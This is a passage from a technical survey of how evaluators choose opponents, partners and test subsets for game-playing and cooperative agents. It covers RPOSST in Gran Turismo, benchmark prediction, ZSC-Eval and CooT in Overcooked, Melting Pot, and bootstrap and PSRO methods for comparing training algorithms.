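In each game, the study set aside 20%, 40% or 60% of the policies at random, with 100 random splits at each percentage. It used the remaining "tuning" policies to choose one, two or three opponents, then compared the held-out policies' test scores with their scores against the whole pool, which still included the held-out policies as opponents. The target weight on opponent j was proportional to exp(−βa_j), where a_j is the tuning policies' average score against that opponent and β was 0, 1, 2 or 4. Weights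 are equal when β = 0, and larger values emphasise harder opponents. With β = 4, an opponent that policies beat 20% of the time counts about 11 times as much as one they beat 80% of the time.

The experiment compared RPOSST with five simpler methods. "Minimax uniform" looks for the set with the smallest maximum error under equal weights. Of two variants, one guards against only the worst policy and the other against only the worst target weights. A greedy method adds one opponent at a time, and the last method minimises the average error. The table gives the results for tests with two opponents and 20% of policies held out.

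| Game | Policies | How RPOSST did |
|---|---|---|
| Racing Arrows | 50 per role | Much better than most methods on the hardest cases, and about as good as minimax uniform |
| Poker, 2012 | 12 | Among the methods with the lowest errors |
| Poker, 2017 | 15 | Substantially better than the next best method on the four hardest cases |
| Gran Turismo, wins | 46 | Noticeably better on the four hardest cases |
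| Gran Turismo, penalty for collisions | 43 | Similar to the other methods |

Minimising the average error usually gave worse results than optimising for bad cases, and optimising for difficult policies generally helped more than optimising for different target weights. RPOSST led in the 2017 poker data because it could weight opponents unequally. The differences between the methods were mostly smaller with 40% or 60% of policies held out, or with one or three opponents.

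In the last version of Gran Turismo, both drivers scored −1 if they collided. All the methods had larger errors than when only wins counted. Whether two cars collide depends on how both drive, so a policy's record against two opponents may be of little use for predicting its collisions with others. The scores also ranged from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which may account for some of the increase.

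A larger Racing Arrows experiment was closer to how developers would use such a test. It had 500 policies per role, 20 for tuning and 480 held out. RPOSST was almost always among the best methods. But the policies were spread evenly over all possible angles, so a random 20 would probably cover the range fairly well.

The experiments held out policies but not target weights, since they used the same four formulas to choose the opponents and to measure the errors. They therefore don't show what happens when a developer's priorities change unexpectedly. Morrill and colleagues published the errors only as charts. The error scale for Gran Turismo wins extends to 0.4, so at least some of the methods probably misjudged the hardest policies by tens of percentage points.

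### Why opponents 16 and 41

In Gran Turismo, RPOSST chose opponents 16 and 41 in 90 of the 100 splits. The published win rates show that each of these opponents separates some policies that the other does not. On average, the 46 policies won 67% of their races against opponent 16 and 49% against opponent 41. Five policies won every race against opponent 16, but their win rates against opponent 41 ranged from 25% to 100%. Policies 3 and 45 both lost every race against opponent 41. Policy 3 also lost every race against opponent 16, but policy 45 won 85% of its races against that opponent.

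*RPOSST* (2023), Sony AI's account of its own work, reports that policies 1, 29 and 43 were the strongest both against the two opponents and in the full matrix. With the two opponents weighted equally, these policies won 40, 39 and 37 of their 40 races. Two other policies won 36, so third place depended on a single race. Policy 1 was a built-in driver in an overpowered car, which leaves policies 29 and 43 as the top candidates.

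The pair is less accurate for the scores themselves. Every race has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate over the whole matrix is 50%. Against opponents 16 and 41, weighted equally, it is 58%, so the test overestimates the policies' win rates against all 46 opponents, also weighted equally, by an average of 8 percentage points. This does not affect the ranking if every policy gains about the same amount, but a developer who wants the population score would have to correct for it. Axelrod's equation has a constant that makes this correction, whereas RPOSST's score is always a weighted average of results. Morrill and colleagues did not compare their method with a regression or with randomly chosen opponents.

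They consider the consistent choice of opponents an advantage because it makes evaluations reproducible. This consistency is weaker evidence that the choice is right, since two splits shared on average about 30 of their 37 tuning policies. The greedy method was almost as consistent, choosing opponents 32 and 39 in 87 splits, but it had larger errors on the hardest policies.

### Noise in the matrix

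RPOSST treats the results in the matrix as exact, but with 20 races per pairing, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Searching 1,035 pairs for the one with the smallest errors will therefore partly favour pairs that look representative by luck. The 100 splits cannot show this because they all used the same races.

Noise also affects the scores of new policies. Forty races against two opponents give a standard error of up to 8 points, compared with 1.6 points for 920 races against all 46. Reducing the error to 2.5 points would take about 400 races, or 200 against each opponent. The number of races then falls by a factor of 2.3, not the 23 that Sony AI reports. The developer still needs only two opponents, which may matter more if the opponents are human testers.

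### When the matrix pays for itself

The factor of 23 also leaves out the cost of building the matrix. Playing 37 tuning policies against 46 opponents takes 37 × 46 = 1,702 pairings. Each later policy then plays two opponents instead of 46, which saves 44 pairings. The number of later policies needed to recover the cost is

1,702 / 44 ≈ 38.7

so the method starts to save work with the 39th new policy. For 100 new policies, it takes 1,902 pairings in total instead of 4,600.

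The matrix requires fewer races when the opponents are themselves tuning policies. If policy 41 wins 65% of its races against policy 16, policy 16 has won 35% against policy 41, so one set of races fills two entries. Races between a policy and its own copy are also unnecessary. This leaves 999 pairings, and the developer saves that many after testing 23 new policies. If the developer would have tested the tuning policies against every opponent anyway, the matrix requires no extra races. Adaptive sampling, which stops playing a pairing once its result is clear enough, could reduce the number of races further.

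More careful testing delays the break-even point. If the developer runs 200 races against each of the two opponents, each new policy saves 520 races instead of 880. The 1,702 pairings took 34,040 races at 20 races per pairing, so the developer would have to test 66 new policies to save that many.

A developer should also occasionally play a new policy against the whole pool to see whether the test still works. Doing this for one policy in ten would only raise the original break-even point from 39 to 43. It could also catch policies that do well against opponents 16 and 41 because they exploit some peculiarity of those two, as happened with one of Axelrod's representatives.

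### The link to educational testing

Exam designers have long had to choose a short test from a large bank of questions. They often use item response theory (IRT), which predicts how likely a person is to answer each question correctly. In a common version, a person of ability θ succeeds with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates people of different abilities. The information a question provides about a person's ability is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the person has an even chance of answering correctly. If the chance is 95%, the question provides only about a fifth as much. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that information adds up across questions only if the results are independent once ability is known.

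If we replace questions with opponents and use the same a for all of them, this becomes the Elo model, with an opponent's rating as its difficulty. A developer could then choose opponents by formula, without playing every tuning policy against every opponent. Morrill and colleagues do not assume that skill is a single number, so their method can allow for cycles but needs the results of all those games.

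The Gran Turismo data suggest that a single skill rating would not fully capture how results depend on the opponent. Policy 17 won 80% of its races against opponent 41, which won 65% of its races against opponent 16. Elo predicts from these results that policy 17 should beat opponent 16 about 88% of the time, but it won only 55%. Luck may explain part of the gap, since each figure comes from 20 races. Under a single-skill model, a race between a strong policy and a weak opponent provides little information because the strong policy should almost always win. RPOSST can still choose the weak opponent if some policies do worse against it than expected from their other results.

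### Policies stronger than any before

The held-out policies were randomly chosen snapshots from a single training run, most of them taken 75 epochs apart. For a typical held-out policy, the tuning policies therefore included similar snapshots from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. A developer who continues training, or starts a new run, will produce policies that aren't bracketed in this way. Holding out the latest snapshots or an entire run would have been a harder and more realistic test.

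Researchers have studied this problem more thoroughly for language models, where they try to predict a model's score on a benchmark from a few of the benchmark's questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Drawing questions at random and fitting a regression beat most of the more elaborate methods. All the methods relied on new models resembling the ones used to fit them, and they became much less accurate when the new models were stronger.

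In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) measured this loss of accuracy. Their own method selects questions that predict the overall score without duplicating one another, then fits a regression. They first tested it on models similar to those it was fitted to. They then fitted it to models from the weaker half and tested it on the strongest 30%. The table shows each method's root-mean-square errors with 10% of the questions.

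| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Selected questions and regression | 1.93 | 11.36 |
| Method based on IRT | 2.35 | 4.28 |
| Random questions, plain average | 3.54 | 3.82 |
| Random questions, corrected average | 3.02 | 3.57 |

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt introduced the corrected average, which uses older models' results to estimate whether the random sample was unusually easy or hard. The method that was best for similar models had the largest error of these four for stronger models, while the random samples were hardly affected. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using their selected questions for much stronger or weaker models, which may pass or fail all of them.

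The Gran Turismo test has the same ceiling. Policy 1 already won every race against opponents 16 and 41, so a better policy could not score higher. If future policies are much stronger, the developer will need new opponents. Random selection is less practical here than for benchmarks, because 10% of a benchmark is usually dozens or hundreds of questions, while two randomly drawn opponents could easily both be unrepresentative.

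*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) proposes adapting the test to each new model. The model first answers a fixed set of questions. The method then finds older models that gave similar answers and uses their results to choose further questions. A racing developer could similarly use the races against opponents 16 and 41 to find the tuning policies that a new policy most resembles, and then pick a few more opponents to suit it. This would be less simple than a fixed test, since different policies would face different opponents.

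Developers who want to find faults rather than estimate a score need a different kind of test. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) use a group of policies to pick difficult starting situations in four simplified Atari games. They keep a situation only if at least one policy in the group survives it, which proves it can be survived, and they prefer situations in which many of the others fail. RPOSST had judged tests with several policies two years earlier, though Betten and colleagues believed the idea was new. The situations they selected were harder for 20 other policies than situations selected with a single policy. In one test suite for the submarine game Seaquest, those 20 policies failed about 92% of the situations, although all were strong players.

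## Choosing test partners for cooperative games

In a cooperative game, the players share their rewards, and there are often several equally good ways to divide the work. Players who train together settle on one of them, which researchers call a convention, and they may fail with a good partner who has learned another.

Suppose two players score a point whenever they choose the same colour. An agent that always chooses red scores 1 with a partner who always chooses red and 0 with a partner who always chooses blue. The test needs both partners, but an evaluator couldn't learn this from ratings of their strength, because they are equally competent.

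*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in a game where three predators score when at least two of them catch the prey at the same time. Teams trained with the learning algorithm IPPO averaged 17.0 points, teams trained with another algorithm, VDN, averaged 14.3, and teams that mixed players from both averaged 2.4. Conventions matter less in some games, and the researchers left out several tasks where players from different training runs worked together without significant trouble.

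Evaluators of cooperative agents can't rely on the worst case either. The worst possible partner refuses to help, so every agent does badly with it and the results don't separate good agents from bad ones. This differs from competitive games such as Go, where the adversary that beat KataGo revealed a real weakness in the program.

### Partners with their own preferences

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to build and choose test partners. ZSC stands for zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner without practising together first. The main test is Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soup. The kitchen's layout determines how much they have to cooperate.

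The method first creates candidate partners by giving each one a taste for certain actions. A candidate's reward is

r_w = r + Σ_k w_k φ_k

where r is the ordinary reward of the game, φ_k is 1 when event k happens and 0 otherwise, and w_k is how much the candidate likes or dislikes that event. The weight for fetching an onion, for instance, can be −20, 0 or 10. At most three events have a nonzero weight, which rules out very odd behaviour, and keeping r in the formula discourages sabotage. The candidate trains alongside a second player who receives only the ordinary reward, and who therefore learns an approximate best response to the candidate. The researchers discarded candidates who could not deliver any soup even with this second player, which left up to 194 in a layout.

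The best responses also provide a scale for scoring. An agent's score with partner j is

(agent's points with j) / (best response's points with j)

If an agent earns 40 points with each of two partners, and the best responses earn 40 with the first and 140 with the second, the agent's scores are 1 and 0.29. Average points would hide this difference. If training produces a poor approximation of the best response, the agent will look better than it is.

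Wang, Zhang and colleagues combine the scores by dropping the top and bottom quarters and averaging the rest. This makes the result less sensitive to a few unusual scores, but it can hide the failures that a varied set of partners should reveal. An agent that scores 0.8 with fifteen partners and 0 with five others gets 0.8 with this method, whereas a plain average would be 0.6. The researchers also recommend reporting the spread of scores.

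### Diversity among best responses

Two different partners can call for the same behaviour. If one cook avoids fetching plates and another avoids delivering soup, the best response to both may be to do all the serving and let them fill the pots. A test with both cooks would then check the same skill twice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore choose partners that call for different best responses.

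They describe each best response by a vector θ that counts how often each event occurs in a game. The similarity of two responses is the dot product of their vectors, and the diversity of a set of partners is the determinant of the table of similarities. For two partners this is

det K = (θ₁·θ₁)(θ₂·θ₂) − (θ₁·θ₂)²

Suppose there are only two events, fetching onions and serving soup. If one response only fetches onions, (1, 0), and the other only serves, (0, 1), the determinant is 1 × 1 − 0² = 1. If the second response is instead (0.8, 0.6), which is more like the first, the determinant falls to 1 × 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Two identical responses give 0. The determinant is the square of the area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span.

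There are more than 10¹⁶ ways to choose even ten partners from 194 candidates, so the method draws many sets at random and keeps the one with the largest determinant. It draws them using a determinantal point process, which makes each set's probability proportional to its determinant. It then adds earlier versions of the chosen partners, saved when they could earn about half as many points, so that the test includes different levels of skill.

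Two properties of the determinant can affect which partners are chosen. With raw counts, the determinant increases when a response contains more of the same events. If the first response in the example fetched twice as many onions, the determinant would rise from 1 to 4, although the two responses would be no more different in kind. The number of event types also limits the size of the set. With two types, any three responses have a determinant of zero, even if all three differ, because one vector is always a linear combination of the other two. An evaluator who wants more partners than there are event types needs a more detailed description of behaviour.

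In one Overcooked layout, the researchers compared this selection with one that maximised the diversity of the partners' own behaviour. For sets of the same size, choosing by best responses gave more diverse best responses, as expected, since the method maximises that diversity. The partners it chose also behaved more diversely.

### Results with people and in football

The final test used 20 partners for most Overcooked layouts and 30 for two. At 50 games per partner, testing an agent with 20 partners takes 1,000 games, compared with 9,700 for all 194 candidates. Somebody must first train every candidate and a best response to each, but other researchers can then reuse the partners.

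To check the rankings, Wang, Zhang and colleagues had 145 people play with agents in two layouts, for about a minute per agent. The table shows how five training methods ranked with different kinds of partners in the Counter Circuit layout. The first four train an agent with a variety of artificial partners, and the fifth, self-play, trains it with copies of itself. The imitators are programs trained on records of human play.

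| Training method | People | Selected partners | Imitators of people | Self-play agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play (HSP) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fictitious co-play (FCP) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum entropy population (MEP) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperative open-ended learning (COLE) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An evaluator who used only self-play agents as partners would have picked COLE, which people ranked second to last by points scored. The rank correlation with the human results, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, was 1.0 for the selected partners, 0.6 for the imitators and 0.1 for the self-play agents. In the other layout, Coordination Ring, the selected partners and the imitators produced the same ranking, which had a correlation of 0.9 with the human one. The evidence that selected partners predict human results better than imitators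 do therefore comes from a single layout. Five methods can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck, but self-play was easy to place because it came last with every kind of partner.

The selected partners may also favour HSP, which trains its agents with partners made in much the same way. HSP came first in 13 of 27 comparisons, which covered nine layouts and three sizes of training population. In Coordination Ring it came second with the selected partners but third with people.

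In two of the older layouts, all the methods scored almost the same, and even self-play did well. One of these kitchens lets each cook complete every step alone. When a game hardly requires cooperation, testing reveals little about it, whichever partners are chosen. The differences between methods grew in new layouts where the cooks had to pass ingredients both ways or share a narrow corridor, and when the researchers added more recipes.

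They also tried the method in a football simulator, with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper. Six partners formed 168 combinations of teammates, with ten games for each. Self-play scored 0.20, and the other six methods scored between 0.66 and 0.81. The best five methods scored at least 0.75, and their 95% confidence intervals all overlapped. As with Axelrod's five representatives, the test identified the poor method but could not rank the best ones.

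Wang, Zhang and colleagues select a set of partners meant to resemble those an agent will meet in use. They do not compare scores from the selected partners with scores against all the candidates. That comparison would measure something else, since the pool contains many similar partners and its average depends on how often each kind happens to arise. Their method needs no results from existing agents, unlike the one used in Gran Turismo, but this also means developers have no measured error to check in advance.

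### What happened with random partners

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of selection matters. Their agent, also called CooT, adapts to its partner using records of the pair's recent games. They evaluated it with partners selected for diverse best responses, usually ten per layout, and then repeated the evaluation in Coordination Ring with two randomly drawn sets of partners. The table gives average points and standard deviations. The last column comes from a separate experiment with 36 people in the same layout.

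| Agent | Selected partners | First random set | Second random set | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 41.1 ± 10.0 | 46.5 ± 1.6 | 36.1 ± 2.6 | 40.5 |
| MEP | 40.3 ± 3.5 | 36.6 ± 6.2 | 38.1 ± 2.1 | 53.0 |
| CooT | 38.3 ± 3.7 | 46.0 ± 4.1 | 47.3 ± 12.9 | 63.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 26.2 ± 1.8 | 30.8 ± 1.5 | 33.8 ± 2.0 | 51.0 |

Behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded best responses, came last with all three sets of artificial partners. The order of the other three agents was different with each set, although Wang, Chuang and colleagues conclude that relative performance is stable. HSP came first with the selected partners and with the first random set, but third with the second random set. Three of the six pairs of agents switched order between the selected partners and the second random set, a normalised Kendall-tau distance of 0.5.

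Most of these changes could be noise. The results for the selected partners come from three training runs per agent, and less than 3 points separate the top three agents. CooT led by 9 points with the second random set, but its own results varied by more than that between runs. The experiment supports the conclusion that all three sets identified the weakest agent, but it does not show that either random or selected partners can reliably rank similar agents.

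The test also used a layout where CooT had no clear advantage over HSP or MEP to begin with. CooT's largest lead was in a version of Coordination Ring with several recipes, where it earned 46 points and the next best method earned 30. Repeating the test there would show whether that lead depends on the choice of partners.

The two studies are easier to reconcile because they changed different things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared different kinds of partners, and the rankings changed because agents trained by self-play behave very differently from people. Wang, Chuang and colleagues compared different samples of partners who all had their own preferences. If a pool is already varied, ten random members will usually cover much of the variety, so careful selection adds less.

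There is some evidence that these partners were varied. CooT reports low scores when partners were paired with best responses trained for other partners, and only the original pairs did well. This may be partly because a response trained with one partner copes badly with any change, even when the new partner needs much the same help.

Selection should matter more when an important kind of partner is rare, because a random sample can miss it. A random sample of rock-paper-scissors bots could likewise miss the few that beat a language model. If 20 of 200 candidates need an unusual response, about a third of random sets of ten contain none of them. A set chosen so that its members call for different best responses is more likely to include one.

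The human results also show that testing with diverse artificial partners doesn't guarantee the same ranking as testing with people. HSP scored highest with the selected partners and lowest with people, while the second random set gave the same best two agents as the human tests. This doesn't show that random selection is better, because there were only four agents and scores varied so much between runs. People also played eight rounds in a row with each agent and could adapt to it, which the artificial partners could not.

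### Groups of partners

The football test used only six partners because the method needs a best response to each combination of teammates. The number of combinations grows as quickly in cooperative games as in auctions. Melting Pot, a collection of games from DeepMind, avoids the problem by fixing in advance which kinds of groups an agent will face.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) defines a scenario as a game environment together with a background population of trained bots. The agents under test can practise in the environment without limit but never meet the bots before the test. Their score is the average return of the tested players only. The first version had about 85 scenarios in 21 environments, with between two and sixteen players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022)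 expanded it to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 environments, so each environment still has only about five scenarios on average.

Some scenarios place a few tested agents among many bots to check whether the agents can pick up the majority's habits. In others, tested agents are the majority, and the test is whether cooperation continues with a few unfamiliar bots present. A maker of self-driving cars would need both tests, since its cars may be a small minority on the road at first and a majority later. Most of the games mix cooperation and competition.

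The designers decide how they want a bot to behave, train it with suitable rewards and run 10 to 30 games to check that it does. For a game in which players harvest berries but must also keep a river clean, they made a bot that cleans only when others are cleaning. These bots can test for specific abilities, such as responding to conditional cooperation, but the designers have to think of the behaviour first.

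Training scores did not always predict scores in the test scenarios. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the whole group's reward. In two of the games, these agents did about as well in training as agents that maximised their own reward, but in the test scenarios they scored closer to random play. They had learned only to cooperate, and bots that did not cooperate took advantage of them. In a game about chemical reactions, another algorithm did well in training and in the scenarios with bots, but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent, because some of the agents it trained had learned specialised roles.

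These results compare training with testing, so they do not show how well an agent's average over the existing scenarios predicts its score in a new one. Measuring that requires held-out scenarios. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a 2024 contest in which entrants developed agents based on language models using feedback on public scenarios, and the organisers then scored the agents on held-out ones. *Beyond the high score* (2025) instead estimates each entry's cooperative abilities from its results in a Melting Pot contest and the demands of each scenario. If accurate, such a profile could predict an entry's score in a new scenario with a different mix of demands, which a single average cannot do.

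The number of agents under test can matter as much as who their partners are. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Suppose the partners choose 1 with probability ⅓, and a single agent under test chooses it with probability p. The chance that exactly one of the two partners chooses 1 is 4/9, and so is the chance that neither does. The team's chance of winning is therefore

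(1 − p) × 4/9 + p × 4/9 = 4/9

whatever the agent does. A test with one agent and two such partners could not distinguish any policy from any other. With two copies of the agent and one partner, the chance of winning becomes (1 − p)(⅓ + p), which is 0 if the agent always chooses 1 and at most 4/9. Two agents that divide the roles, with one always choosing 0 and the other always choosing 1, win ⅔ of the time.

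For larger games, the researchers tested every possible split between the agents under test and their partners. A team of five has four such splits, so at 128 games per split, testing one pair of trained teams took 512 games. Two algorithms with three training runs each form nine pairs of teams. The researchers usually tested only three of the nine, chosen to include every run, which reduced the total from 4,608 games to 1,536.

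Agents were tested with unfamiliar partners in every possible pairing. An agent that models its teammates' behaviour did significantly better than a version without the model in three of five tasks, and slightly better in the other two. The unfamiliar partners came from new runs of the same five algorithms that had produced the training partners, so the test shows that the agent can handle new conventions, but not necessarily players of a different kind.

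### How many partners are enough

In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) offer a theoretical way to count the responses a cooperative agent needs. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner, and it is a minimum coverage set if removing any member would leave some partner without a best response. They use this idea to choose training partners, but the idea also suggests how many partners a test needs.

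In one of their games, two players each walk to a corner of a grid, and their reward depends on which corners they reach:

| Agent's corner | Partner at A | Partner at B | Partner at C | Partner at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response to a partner who always goes to the same corner is to go there too, so the minimum coverage set has four members, one for each corner. Partners who vary their choice add nothing to it. For example, if a partner goes to A or B with equal probability and the agent cannot see which, going to A or B earns 5 on average and going to C or D earns 6. The best response is then to go to C or D, which is not the best response to a partner who always goes to A or one who always goes to B, but is already in the set.

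A test needs at least four partners to check all four responses, one for each corner. Four may not be enough, because the agent also has to work out which response its partner needs. This is easy with a partner who always goes to A and harder with one who goes there 55% of the time. Rahman and colleagues used 15 test partners in this game, including some who chose their corners partly at random.

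An evaluator who can accept a small loss may need to check fewer responses. In the corner game, an agent that goes to whichever of A or B is better for each partner is never more than 2 points below the best possible result, so these two responses are nearly as good as all four.

A coverage set also contains no information about how common each kind of partner is, so an evaluator who wants a population score still needs the target weights.

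In most games nobody can list the best response to every partner. Rahman and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches for a chosen number of distinct responses and trains a partner to match each one. It found all four responses in the corner game. In a game where two players collect three objects together, each of the six possible orders is a separate response. The algorithm found five of them in each of three runs and four in another, so a test built from the partners in any of these runs would have missed at least one order.

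Overcooked has far more possible behaviours, and its minimum coverage set is unknown, so the number of test partners is a practical choice. An evaluator can still look for gaps by training a new partner and checking whether any existing best response works well with it. In the CooT study, responses learned with one group of partners did badly with the other group, which suggests that many kinds of partner remained uncovered.

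## Comparing training algorithms through the agents they produce

Developers often have to choose a training algorithm rather than a finished agent. Training involves chance, because a neural network usually starts with random weights and learns from randomly generated games. Two runs of the same algorithm can therefore produce agents that play very differently. An evaluator learns little about the algorithm from testing one agent, and so has to sample training runs as well as opponents.

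### Resampling the training runs

Li and Wellman treat the choice of an algorithm as a strategy in a game. A player who chooses an algorithm is represented by one of its agents, drawn at random. Each agent comes from a different random seed, the number that fixes all the chance events in a training run. Their method has five steps:

1. Train each algorithm with several seeds.
2. Play all the agents against each other and record the average payoffs.
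3. For each algorithm, draw as many agents as it has, with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
4. Build an empirical game with one strategy per algorithm from the drawn agents' payoffs, and compute the scores of interest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and report how much the scores vary.

With n agents per algorithm, the payoff to algorithm a against algorithm b in one resampled game is

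U(a, b) = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j u(a_i, b_j)

where a_i is the i-th agent drawn for a. Statisticians call this kind of resampling the bootstrap. It requires no new matches, because every payoff is already in the table from step 2.

Suppose nine of an algorithm's ten agents earn 6 points and the other earns 1, for an average of 5.5. About 35% of resamples leave out the bad agent and average 6, while 26% include it at least twice and average 5 or less. This spread shows that the average depends heavily on one run. But resampling only reuses the agents in the sample. If each run has a 10% chance of failing, a set of ten runs will include no failures 35% of the time, and neither will any resample of it.

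With ten draws per algorithm, about 19% of the matches used to estimate an algorithm's payoff against itself pair an agent with an exact copy. Copies share conventions that agents from separate runs may not share. If copies cooperate better as a result, the estimate is too high, and the algorithm will look more stable at equilibrium than it would if every match paired independently trained agents.

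### Two negotiation games

Li and Wellman tested 17 ways of producing a negotiator. In their game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of three kinds of goods. Each has private values for the goods, but the whole pool is worth 10 points to either player. If they never agree, both get nothing. In one version, they have ten rounds and delay doesn't reduce a deal's value. In the other, they have up to 30 rounds, but the game has a 12.5% chance of ending each round, and a deal loses 6.5% of its value with each round of delay.

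Fourteen of the 17 were learning algorithms or variants of them. The other three were simple rules: accept any offer, never accept an offer, and act at random. Each had ten seeds, so the payoff table had 170 rows and 170 columns. Filling it took up to 578 million games, at 20,000 per entry. Li and Wellman then drew a million resampled games from the table. In each one, they computed every algorithm's average score with equal weights and its regret at the highest-entropy equilibrium, which Nash averaging uses.

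The table shows six of the algorithms in the ten-round game. R-NaD is a self-play method designed to approach an equilibrium. IDPPO and MAPPO are simpler forms of self-play, and fictitious co-play trains an agent with partners of varied skill. "With search" means the agent also looks ahead before each move.

| Algorithm | Regret at equilibrium | Place by regret | Average score | Place by average |
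|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-NaD with search | 0.002 | 1 | 6.16 | 2 |
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 3 | 5.98 | 6 |
| IDPPO with search | 0.480 | 8 | 6.09 | 3 |
| MAPPO | 0.721 | 10 | 5.60 | 13 |
| Fictitious co-play | 1.116 | 14 | 5.80 | 10 |
| Act at random | 4.274 | 17 | 2.39 | 17 |

IDPPO with search has a better average score than plain R-NaD, but R-NaD has lower regret. Both differences are well outside the 95% confidence intervals, so more seeds would probably not settle which agent is better. Li and Wellman attribute such disagreements to success against weak strategies that a rational opponent would not use. The three simple rules alone make up 18% of an equally weighted average over all 17 strategies.

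Fictitious co-play produced agents that agreed to deals readily. This hurt their results a lot at equilibrium in the ten-round game, but in the game that penalised delay they ranked sixth by regret and fifth by average score. In the same game, the rule that never accepts an offer beat random play on average score, 2.69 to 2.37, but had the largest regret of the 17 strategies compared.

Li and Wellman favour regret partly because it ranked the same four algorithms highest, in the same order, in both games. This is fairly weak evidence, because the confidence intervals of the top three overlapped in the ten-round game, and equal weights gave the same top four in the other game, in a slightly different order.

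Search improved both scores for every network it was added to. The agents with search ran 200 simulations per decision, so they used more computation during play. A developer without enough computing power for this might prefer plain R-NaD, which ranked third by regret in both games.

Li and Wellman also recorded which algorithm earned the most against each algorithm, including itself. In many resampled games, IDPPO was the best response to IDPPO, and MAPPO was the best response to MAPPO. They suggest that such algorithms produce agents overfitted to agents trained by the same algorithm. Some of the effect may come from matches between exact copies of an agent.

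### Growing a population

Two of the 17 entries were versions of policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an algorithm that builds an empirical game as it trains. Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced it in 2017. It resembles the procedure for checking equilibria in trading games, except that it trains new strategies instead of picking them from a list. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, describe the steps:

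1. Start with a small population of policies for each player, often a single random policy, and simulate the payoffs between them.
2. Use the payoffs to choose a mixture of each player's policies.
3. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures, with a new draw for each game.
4. Add the new policies to the populations, simulate the missing payoffs and return to step 2.

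In a two-player game where each population has k policies, each round adds 2k + 1 entries to the payoff table. The meta-strategy solver is the rule that chooses the mixture in step 2, which determines what the new policy learns to beat. If the solver returns an equilibrium of the current empirical game, PSRO becomes the double oracle algorithm. Weighting all policies equally gives fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest policy gives ordinary self-play. Projected replicator dynamics (PRD) is a solver that searches for an equilibrium but keeps every policy's probability above a minimum.

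Strategy exploration is the problem of deciding which strategies to add. Patrick Jordan, Julian Schvartzman and Michael Wellman studied it in 2010, before PSRO existed. The obvious choice, a best response to the current equilibrium, may add little that is useful against other mixtures. They proposed adding instead the strategy that gains most by deviating from a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to itself within the empirical game.

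Versions of PSRO are difficult to compare because each one builds its own population. The double oracle algorithm always chooses an equilibrium of its own empirical game, so it has zero regret in that game in every round. Low regret within a population can be a sign of poor exploration, as in the game that included only rock and paper, because a better version of PSRO might have found a strategy that exposes the agent's weakness.

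### One population, two regrets

Measuring regret against every strategy in the full game solves this problem, but the evaluator still has to choose a mixture to represent each population. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, show that the choice can decide which method looks better. Their smallest example has three strategies, with these payoffs to the player choosing the row:

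| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Strategy 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Strategy 2 beats both others, so at equilibrium both players use it. Suppose double oracle and fictitious play both start with strategy 1. The best response to strategy 1 is strategy 3, so both add it. Double oracle then puts all its weight on strategy 3 and adds the best response to it, strategy 2. Fictitious play gives strategies 1 and 3 equal weight. Against this mixture, strategy 3 earns 1.5 and strategy 2 earns 1.05, so fictitious play adds strategy 3 again and adds strategy 2 only in the following round.

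The table gives each player's regret in the full game.

| Round | Double oracle's strategies | Regret of its equilibrium | Fictitious play's strategies | Regret of its equal-weight mixture | Regret of its equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 2 | 1, 3 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1, 3, 3 | 1.37 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1.03 | 0 |

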